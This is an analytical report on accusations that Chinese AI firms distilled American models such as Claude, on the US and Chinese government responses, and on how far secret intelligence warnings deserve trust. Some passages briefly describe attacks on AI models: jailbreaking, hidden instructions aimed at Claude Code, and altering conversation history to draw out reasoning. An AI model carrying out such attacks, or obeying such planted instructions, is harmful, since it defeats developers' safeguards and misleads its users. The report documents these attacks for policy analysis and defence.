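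According to Anthropic, one user in the 2026 report, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. His stated goal was access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, which he never got. Anthropic did not report any similar attempt by the users it linked to the Chinese government.

The nearest Chinese equivalent is SweetSpecter, which both sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff in 2024 and used ChatGPT for help with its hacking. The emails are evidence that the group wanted something from inside the company. Its questions to ChatGPT looked much like any other hacker's, and on their own would have given OpenAI no reason to think that the company was a target.

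## Is mass copying of model outputs by Chinese companies an act of the state?

American developers and three US agencies say that Chinese AI companies have collected millions of answers from American models and trained their own models on them. The evidence against the companies is fairly strong, but no public evidence shows a Chinese official ordering, paying for or directing the copying. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

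### How distillation works

To distil a model through a paid interface, a company writes a program that sends the stronger "teacher" model thousands of questions, saves the replies and discards the bad ones. The company then trains its own weaker "student" model to produce similar text.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case of such copying in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for a report that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is economic, because a team can pay for a difficult answer once and then reuse it.

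A developer can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts against a list of criteria, then adjust the student to favour the kind of attempt that scored well. Or the teacher can write exercises for the student to practise on. In both cases the student may learn a skill without imitating the teacher's wording.

The student model can learn only from what appears in the teacher's answers, so distillation is better suited to copying particular skills, such as writing code or solving a problem in steps, than to copying a whole model. It doesn't reveal the teacher's training data or methods. The copier also needs a capable model to start with and enough chips to train it, whereas someone who stole the weights could skip the training.

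### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate figures and evidence for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
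|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; technical details of the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
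| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four-fifths | Coding and use of software tools | Technical details and servers; timing matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies and was named in much of the coverage, but it accounted for about 1% of the exchanges.

The case against MiniMax is the most detailed because Anthropic caught the company before it released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A company using Claude only for office work would have had little reason to move so fast.

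Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three identifications and that other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services. But it did not publish the payment records, internet addresses or request data, so outsiders cannot check the identifications. It also has a political interest, since it supports American export controls on chips and used the disclosure to argue for them. Even so, its claim to have traced accounts to individual researchers is specific, and the accused companies were well placed to rebut it. None had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

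The figure of 24,000 accounts may reflect the size of commercial resellers' business more than the number of accounts the three companies set up. The companies reached Claude through these resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts.

### Other accusers and much larger numbers

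OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It said it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and better disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes a more specific passage, in which OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had found ways around its access restrictions. Neither passage connects the employees to an official.

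Google also reported attempts to copy Gemini. According to Lawfare, one involved 100,000 queries, which would make it smaller than even DeepSeek's use of Claude.

The numbers then grew quickly. On 10 June Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen, had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so the table includes daily averages for comparison.

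| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | About 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
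| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek sent Claude about 80 times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods but differ by a factor of five. Either Alibaba's copying accelerated sharply in June and July, or Anthropic had linked more accounts to the company by September. Some of the exchanges may not have been for training, because Moonshot had also been passing some of its customers' requests to Claude.

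### How much training data is that?

A rough calculation shows how much 16 million exchanges could contribute to a model. It assumes that each exchange gives the copier 2,000 useful tokens (text fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word) and that a large model's initial training uses 15 trillion tokens. Neither figure comes from the accused companies. The US agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", as quoted by Caixin Global (2026), implies roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, which is at least consistent with the first figure.

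16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.2 per cent

The share would be about 0.05 per cent if each exchange gave only 500 tokens, and about 1 per cent if each gave 10,000, as a long programming task might. No single company had all 16 million exchanges. On the original assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make up 0.002 per cent of the training data, and Alibaba's 151 million would make up 2 per cent.

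So the copied text could have supplied only a tiny part of these models' knowledge. But it could matter a great deal later in development, when, after training on trillions of tokens, developers teach a model particular skills from a much smaller set of chosen examples. The Shanghai researchers used 10,750 examples. DeepSeek's share of the February total was about 14 times that number, and MiniMax's was more than 1,200 times.

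The calculation doesn't show how much the copying helped, since that depends on the quality of the answers and on what each company did with them. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers mass distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. In the spring of 2026, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours a tough American response, acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

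### The wording of the White House memo

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of government departments and agencies. He wrote that the government had information indicating that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models.

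In that phrase, an "entity" could be a company, a university or a ministry. "Based in" gives a location but doesn't identify who is in charge, and "principally" means that some culprits may be in other countries. Defense One reported that Kratsios named no company. The passages quoted by Just Security and other publications mention no Chinese ministry, intelligence service or other state body, and neither does the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

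Kratsios did not publish the information he referred to. He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, the use of prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. His description closely resembles what Anthropic had disclosed two months earlier. The government may have had its own intelligence, or it may have relied largely on the companies, in which case the memo adds little independent support to their accusations.

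He claimed less for the copied models than some of his supporters did. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies offer products that do about as well on selected tests at much lower cost.

Several headlines attributed the copying to China itself rather than to the entities accused of it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) first blames "China-backed actors", which implies official support, but later describes them as mostly China-based, which doesn't. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) called the copying espionage and reported that the culprits were "cracking into" American networks, though distilling a model requires an account rather than a break-in. Newsday kept Kratsios's wording,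 "principally based in China".

### What Washington did about it

The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign organisations carried out such campaigns and who supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would also have to publish a list of the attackers and document any material assistance they received from the governments of the countries concerned.

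That last requirement would produce the evidence that is missing from the public record. It also suggests that the people who wrote the bill thought Beijing's help had not yet been established. If a company was found responsible, officials would vote on whether to add it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The president could also choose to freeze the company's assets. After the committee's vote, both houses of Congress still had to pass the bill, possibly as part of the annual defence bill.

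The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message on 24 April. In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the copying might be intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard technique and that it was open to acting against real theft, but it made no firm commitment.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory with the names and methods that Kratsios's memo had lacked. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, since at least late 2024. The agencies described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and systems that switched to another route whenever a developer blocked one. According to The Next Web, they also accused MiniMax of trying to manipulate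 Claude Code with hidden instructions. They recommended that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, to make those answers less useful for training.

By mid-October, the US government had imposed no penalty for distillation. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had put none of the companies on the Entity List for distillation. (Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025, for helping to modernise China's armed forces.) One section of the Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other companies, including models distilled from theirs. The companies would lose some potential customers but would not be punished for copying.

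### Beijing's replies

China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The Ministry of Commerce responded more fully in July, when American officials were reportedly considering sanctions. In China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

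The first argument is weak, because a company can copy from one generation of American models while training a rival to the next. According to Anthropic, MiniMax switched from copying one generation to copying the next in a day.

The second may well be true, and it would support the ministry's view that distillation is ordinary practice. But many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that permit wide use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell to China at all. So an American start-up that distils a freely licensed Chinese model is not doing what Anthropic accuses MiniMax of.

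After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral method and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry also dismissed the accusations as unfounded and as smears, according to Stan (2026), *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

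The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba had not responded two weeks after Anthropic's letter to the senators, so *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted a former research dean at another Chinese AI company. He called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy because they trained their models on other people's work. In September 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. It paid $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). This weakens Anthropic's claim to sympathy, but it is irrelevant to whether the Chinese companies opened false accounts or officials told them to.

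### Reasons to suspect the state

China's armed forces use the accused companies' models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, documented dozens of army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek. American officials have said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. If that is right, abilities taken from Claude or GPT could end up in a military system, so the American government has good reason to care about the copying.

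Military use of DeepSeek's models is weak evidence that the state ordered the copying. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a defence contractor can build on its models without the company's help. An army can also buy a finished product without having had any part in its training. A contract that predated the copying and required abilities that only an American model had would be much stronger evidence.

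Chinese officials encourage distillation. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. Reuters found that the government's documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. A factory that wants a small, cheap model to inspect its products can distil a Chinese one, and for most factories that would be good enough.

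The most political evidence is a set of prompts in which DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" ways to answer questions about dissidents, Party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. This shows the state's influence on the product, since a Chinese company cannot offer the public a chatbot that criticises the Party. But every Chinese developer faces that constraint, whether its training data comes from Claude or from its own staff, so a company obeying the censors would have written the same prompts even if no official knew it was using Claude.

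Beijing also has the means to stop the copying. It regulates these companies closely, and Chinese law lets its intelligence agencies demand their cooperation. The Americans raised the matter in April and again in July. At the least, Chinese officials had not stopped the copying by July, when Anthropic counted millions of exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks.

The American messages make the advisory's wording harder to interpret. The Chinese government knew of the accusations by September because the US government had delivered them. When the agencies wrote that the copying went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", they presumably meant that officials knew what the companies were doing, perhaps since late 2024. *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026), which closely summarises the advisory, contains no source for that judgement and no indication of which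 officials knew.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders. It is unclear whether this was the agencies' judgement or the reporter's. If it was the agencies', then the American government has itself concluded that China's leaders did not direct the copying.

### Reasons to think it is business

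The companies had an obvious commercial motive. They compete with one another and with American developers, they have fewer advanced chips, and good training examples are expensive to produce. The agencies said that distillation greatly shortened development and reduced costs, and that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it obtained by malicious distillation.

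The way the companies went about it also fits. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. Three-quarters or more of the traffic that Anthropic found in February came from one company, and it was after coding and the use of software tools, the abilities that business customers pay for most readily. Each company also seems to have run its own campaign. A government that had organised the copying could have asked each question once and passed the answers to all of them, and the companies' overlapping requests look more like competition than a shared plan. (An incompetent or secretive government might have paid for the same answers several times, so this argument is suggestive at best.)

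It is unclear whether much of the conduct is illegal, which makes it easier for a company to take part without official protection. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Breaking a developer's terms is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit. Prosecutors could try to treat the outputs as trade secrets, but that argument would be novel, because the developer sells those outputs to anyone with an account. Just Security's article on imposing costs considers the American law against unauthorised computer access a better fit, because the copiers used false credentials to get round restrictions. Benjamin Jensen, of the think tank CSIS, asked Congress in 2025 to criminalise deliberate distillation that breaches a developer's terms, which suggests that existing law does not clearly do so.

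The legal doubt also affects sanctions. The State Department sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up under an act that covers the theft of trade secrets, so the act would apply to the distillers only if a model's answers count as trade secrets.

This evidence favours the explanation that the companies copied for their own reasons and that officials who benefited from the results let them continue. Such tolerance would be consistent with strong state interest but would not amount to state direction. Anthropic's February disclosure describes employees, resellers and payment methods, but no officials. The companies may have received subsidies, but no public evidence shows that subsidies paid for the accounts.

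### November and December 2026

By late autumn, the developers' own defences were having more effect than any government action. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning text copiers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. It had stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them draw out Claude's reasoning, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

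On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). This is some of the best public evidence that the copying mattered, because a company that gained little from distillation would not have been delayed when it became harder. But the evidence rests on one anonymous source, and Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment. That same week the company released GLM-5.4, which was built on a model it already had.

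A new American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Z.AI's source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The two restrictions reinforce each other, since a company with fewer chips has more to gain from copying but less capacity to train on what it copies. They also give the companies, and any official who depends on their models, a stronger motive to obtain an American model's weights. The Reuters report describes delays and efforts to become more efficient, but gives no sign that either company had tried to break into an American developer.

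## How much should a warning count when its evidence is secret?

According to The Korea Daily, US intelligence warned in November 2026 that China was mobilising its government, private companies and ordinary citizens to steal advanced AI and chip technology. The methods included hacking and honey traps, in which a spy seduces a target to get information. Outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind such a claim, but they can decide how far to trust the next one by looking at the figures officials quote in public and at how earlier warnings turned out.

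### What the investigation counts measure

The FBI and MI5 often convey the size of the Chinese threat by citing the number of cases they are working on, but they count quite different things.

| Service and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, July 2020 | Almost half of nearly 5,000, with a new case every 10 hours | Counterintelligence investigations related to China |
| FBI, April 2021 | Over 2,000 | Investigations that "tie back to the Chinese government" |
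| FBI, January 2022 | Over 2,000 | Investigations into the Chinese government's attempts to steal information and technology |
| MI5, July 2022 | Seven times the number in 2018 | Investigations, apparently of Chinese activity |
| MI5, October 2024 | Up 48% in a year | Investigations of threats from all states |
| MI5, October 2025 | Up 35% | People under investigation over threats from all states |
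| MI5, October 2026 | A fourfold rise in a decade | Threats from hostile states, mainly Russia, Iran and China |

Neither service has said how many of these cases concern AI. Wray gave the first figure in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, where he argued that stolen personal data, such as the records of 80 million health insurance customers, would help China develop its own AI tools. A case could therefore involve AI in his sense even if nobody tried to steal an AI model.

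Defense One's *FBI Opens a China-Related Counterintelligence Investigation Every 10 Hours* (2020) took the rate from the speech. Wray repeated it to senators nine months later, according to Defense One's *FBI Opens a Case on Chinese Activity ‘Every 10 Hours’* (2021). By January 2022 the rate had fallen to about one case every 12 hours, according to a speech quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Wray still gave the total as "over 2,000", but he now described the cases more narrowly, as being about theft by the Chinese government. Either the mix of cases had changed in nine months or he was describing much the same cases in stronger terms.

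One new investigation every 10 to 12 hours amounts to between 730 and 880 a year. If the FBI kept up that rate throughout the China Initiative, from November 2018 to February 2022, it opened roughly 2,400 to 2,900 China cases. By Yu's count, the Justice Department charged 148 people under the Initiative, or one for every 16 to 20 investigations. Some charges fell outside the Initiative, and an investigation can succeed without a charge, for instance if it forces a diplomat to go home. Still, investigations seem to lead to public charges only rarely, and those charges can fail, as they did against Anming Hu.

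Wray also told the senators that economic espionage inquiries had risen by 1,300 per cent "over the last several years". That could be a rise from 10 to 140 or from 100 to 1,400.

McCallum's sevenfold rise has the same weakness, and MI5's text of his speech suggests another. He gave the figure just after saying that the service had more than doubled its "previously-constrained effort" against Chinese activity. The 2018 number was probably low partly because MI5 had few people working on China. He also said that an app released that May for people who receive suspicious approaches on networking sites had already produced more than 100 intelligence leads. A service that adds staff and asks the public for tips will open more investigations even if the number of spies stays the same.

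MI5's later figures combine several countries, so they are less informative about China. The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* reports the rise in investigations for 2024, Reuters (2025) reports the rise in people under investigation, and Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports the fourfold rise in threats. Each figure uses a different unit, so nobody can combine them into a trend.

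The FBI's current director, Kash Patel, has instead cited arrests of North Korean, Chinese and Russian spies, which he said rose by 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to SC Media's *Arrests of adversarial nation-state spies escalate, FBI director says*. An arrest is firmer evidence than an open investigation, because agents normally have to satisfy a judge that they have grounds for it. But the total covers three countries, so it could rise without any increase in Chinese cases.

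### A list that outsiders can check

The 224 incidents compiled by CSIS are more useful than any of these totals, because readers can look up each one. The list covers 2000 to February 2023 and excludes spying on countries other than the United States, attempts to smuggle controlled goods to China, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits. An earlier version, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152 entries.

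Of the incidents where CSIS could identify the culprit and the motive, 49 per cent directly involved Chinese military or government employees, up from 45 per cent in the earlier version of the list. Another 41 per cent involved private Chinese citizens, some of whom may have been working for the state.

CSIS also noticed a sharp fall in reported incidents after Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial hacking by governments. The numbers rose again within a year. If the fall was real, it is good evidence that Beijing controlled a fair amount of the hacking, since freelance thieves would have had no reason to stop. (The hackers may instead have taken more care to hide.)

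CSIS calls its list "more anecdotal than we would like", and the entries vary widely in strength. One is Xu Yanjun's conviction. Another is the arrest of Baimadajie Angwang, a New York police officer whom prosecutors accused in 2020 of acting as an illegal Chinese agent. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2023. Some entries also overlap. Ji Chaoqun, who gathered information on engineers for the MSS, appears once for his conduct and again for his conviction. One theft of Space Shuttle data from NASA networks appears in almost identical words under April 2005 and April 2006. The total is therefore a count of public reports, not of separate operations.

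CSIS's *Cyber Incidents Attributed to China* separates reports of hacking that identify particular people or organisations from those that attribute it to China in general. The longer list would be better evidence of state direction if it made the same distinction.

None of the 224 entries concerns an AI laboratory or the theft of an AI model. The closest, from August 2019, describes a group called APT41 that had gathered data from companies in several industries, including machine learning. Two entries concern Apple employees and secrets about self-driving cars. Another concerns Xiang Haitao, who took a predictive algorithm for farming from Monsanto and passed it to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage.

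The list ends three months after the release of ChatGPT, so it is not surprising that it includes no AI laboratories. But without them, the best public record of Chinese espionage supports the claim about AI only by analogy with other industries.

### Warnings that later evidence supported

In July 2021 the United States, NATO and other allies accused China of using contract hackers for espionage and theft. American prosecutors had already charged some of these hackers, including three from a security company called Boyusec in 2017, but outsiders knew little about how the business worked.

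In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of files from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub. The files included contracts, sales material and chats in which employees complained about their pay. I-Soon sold mostly to police bureaus, but also to the MSS and the armed forces. Much of what it offered them was data from Asian governments and telecoms companies. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the Chinese police were investigating the leak, which suggests that the files were genuine.

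In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight I-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors allege that I-Soon broke into some computers at the request of the police or the MSS. In other cases, they allege, it acted on its own initiative, then sold the data or tried to sell it to at least 43 of their bureaus. They say it charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox.

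On the same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Zhou Shuai, a hacker and data broker in Shanghai. *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* reports that he had been selling stolen data and access to hacked networks since at least 2018. In 2020 he appeared to be working from a list of intelligence requirements covering the United States, Russia and Western Europe. The Treasury judged that the list "almost certainly" came from the Chinese Communist Party's intelligence services.

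The leak, the charges and the sanctions together make the 2021 accusation look well founded. The leaked files are especially useful because they came from inside a contractor, not from the governments that made the accusation.

Technical advisories support the services' claims about China's capacity. In February 2024 American agencies and their Five Eyes partners described intrusions into communications, energy, transport and water networks by Volt Typhoon, a group they called Chinese state-sponsored. The hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, because their choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. Beijing denied involvement. American officials later told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese diplomats had come close to admitting it at a private meeting in Geneva.

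In August 2025, Britain's NCSC and its partners named three Chinese technology companies in an advisory about the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign. The hackers collected data from telecoms companies and also reached government, transport, hotel and military networks. The US Treasury had sanctioned one of the three, Sichuan Juxinhe, that January. Both advisories contained technical details that network operators could check against their own systems, so a false account would have been fairly easy to challenge. They show a large and patient hacking programme, but they don't prove Wray's claim that it is bigger than those of all other major nations combined.

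Secret evidence has also badly misled governments. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The analysts had relied heavily on Iraq's past conduct and apparent motives. The intelligence services now warning about AI reason in a similar way, from China's ambitions and its record in other industries. Their position is stronger, because Chinese hacking is recent and well documented. But the Iraq case shows that outsiders who cannot see the evidence may mistake a plausible inference for an observed fact.

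### Did the contractors go after AI developers?

The American charges, the sanctions and the two advisories name no AI developer as a target. Zhou's list covered telecoms data, border crossings, public servants, and people working in religious research and the media. The Treasury says he and a partner, Yin Kecheng, hacked technology companies but does not identify them, so they might include an AI developer. I-Soon's alleged American victims included government agencies, news organisations and critics of Beijing.

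The American advisory of September 2026 names AI developers' products, and gHale reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. But the agencies accused the companies, not the Chinese state, of the copying.

The public evidence, including the most detailed evidence about AI developers, therefore does not link state contracting to those developers. Zhou's list dates from 2020, and a current one could well include AI laboratories, especially since UNC6508, the group that searched a medical institution's email, had AI among its search terms. Secret intelligence may show the link, but outsiders have to take that on trust until such evidence is public.

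### How far a warning should move a reader

A short calculation shows how much trust a warning deserves. Suppose a security chief warns in a speech that the MSS has tried to break into a leading AI developer in the past year. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, which means starting odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that officials would give the warning 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. Honest officials could warn that often about a false claim, since a service may sensibly warn before it has proof.

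odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the warning if true ÷ chance of the warning if false)

1 × (0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60 per cent, so the warning has moved the reader by ten percentage points.

Now suppose officials name an organisation and describe what it did, as MI5 did with the China General Technology Research Institute. They would do this less often even when the claim was true, perhaps 30 per cent of the time, because details can expose a source. They would very rarely do it when the claim was false, perhaps 3 per cent of the time, because the organisation could show that they were wrong. Such a warning is therefore 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to 91 per cent.

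| Probability beforehand | After the general warning | After the specific alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% |

Readers who disagree about official warnings mostly disagree about the 60 per cent, the chance that officials would give the general warning even if it were false. Someone who puts that chance at only 10 per cent gets a ratio of 9, and the general warning then counts for almost as much as the specific one. Earlier warnings help in choosing a figure. The services were right about state contracting before the public could see why, but American officials were wrong about individual academics often enough to justify a higher figure.

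Repeating a warning adds less evidence than it seems to. If five services gave the warning independently, the ratio would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and the reader's confidence would rise to 88 per cent. But the Five Eyes services share intelligence. Britain alone had given 37 countries information to help them defend against Chinese espionage in the year before McCallum's 2022 speech. If all five services rely on the same few reports, their five warnings may be worth little more than one.

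With the same numbers, silence would be stronger evidence than the warning. Officials would stay silent 10 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 40 per cent if it were false, so silence would lower the reader's estimate from 50 per cent to 20. If a service warns constantly about China, outsiders would learn more if it stopped than if it warned again.

### Cases that never reach the public

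The cases that become public depend partly on where investigators look. At the Hoover Institution in 2023, Wray said that each of the FBI's 56 field offices had one coordinator for private companies and another for universities, and that some universities had set aside office space for the bureau. According to DiMolfetta, former officials asked Congress in July 2026 to put more intelligence resources into protecting AI companies. If Congress agrees, the number of known attempts on AI companies will probably rise even if China makes no more of them than before.

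The number of cases can also fall because fewer agents are looking for them. A letter released by the Office of Rep. Grace Meng cites reports that Patel dismissed several agents from the FBI unit that tracks Iranian spies, days before American military operations against Iran began. If the reports are accurate, the FBI may find fewer cases of Iranian spying even if Iran is spying as much as before.

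Many operations go undetected for years, and others stay secret after investigators find them. Volt Typhoon's hackers were inside some networks for at least five years. Zhou was selling stolen data by 2018, and the Justice Department unsealed the charges against him in 2025. If a contractor broke into an AI laboratory this year, with a similar delay the public would not learn of it until 2033. The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

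Victims also decide what to disclose. A developer may be proud to announce that it blocked a phishing campaign, but news of a successful theft would alarm its customers and investors. Public disclosures therefore probably overstate the share of attempts that fail. Leaks are biased too, because a contractor with unhappy staff and poor security is more likely to lose its files than a disciplined intelligence unit.

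Evidence about other countries is too thin to compare them fairly with China. CSIS states that Chinese espionage incidents far outnumber those of any other country, even Russia, but its list covers only China and so cannot support that claim. There is no similar public list of attempts by Russia, Iran, Israel or France to obtain American AI, and China is unlikely to publish a reliable list of American attempts to obtain Chinese AI.

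Western services also describe other states differently. In Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), the entries on Russia and Iran cover hybrid warfare, criminal proxies and threats to dissidents and military sites, but not technology theft. Russia may have little interest in British AI, or MI5 may have more urgent reasons to watch Russian agents. Without comparable records for other states, outsiders can conclude that China is interested in Western AI, but they can't tell how unusual that interest is.

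### Why the evidence stays secret, and what the services could release

The services have good reasons for secrecy. If they quote an intercepted message, its sender will stop using that channel. If only three people attended a meeting, repeating what one of them said may identify an informant and put their life at risk. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that China had killed at least a dozen of the CIA's informants between 2010 and 2012. Publishing details of a hack also shows the hackers which of their servers investigators have found.

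Officials can share details in private. According to the Hoover Institution's transcript, Vigneault told the Stanford audience that "it's not enough to cry wolf". He described using classified information to show a Canadian business leader that guidance components had ended up in Russian drones. These private briefings help a company protect itself, but everyone else has to judge the threat from speeches.

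The services could publish much more about their conclusions without revealing how they reached them. The FBI could give rough ranges for how many of its China cases concern AI companies, how many it closed without finding anything, and how many led to charges or expulsions. An exact number might be risky, because if the FBI announced two cases and the MSS had run five operations, the MSS would learn that three remained undiscovered. Officials could also specify in a warning whether they had seen an actual attempt or were inferring one from China's record. When agencies write that a government was "likely" aware of something, they could add which part of the government they mean and how confident they are.

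MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre could do some of this. McCallum said it would "separate the bluster from the realities", according to Khanna. It could report each year on how many alleged attempts to steal AI it had examined and how many had proved unfounded. Legislators in Britain and the United States who already see secret intelligence could check those reports.

Older intelligence is usually safer to release. The US Treasury published the subjects on Zhou's list five years after he appeared to be working from it. If a later list included model weights or named an AI laboratory, a similar disclosure would provide far better evidence of the Chinese state's intentions than any count of open investigations.
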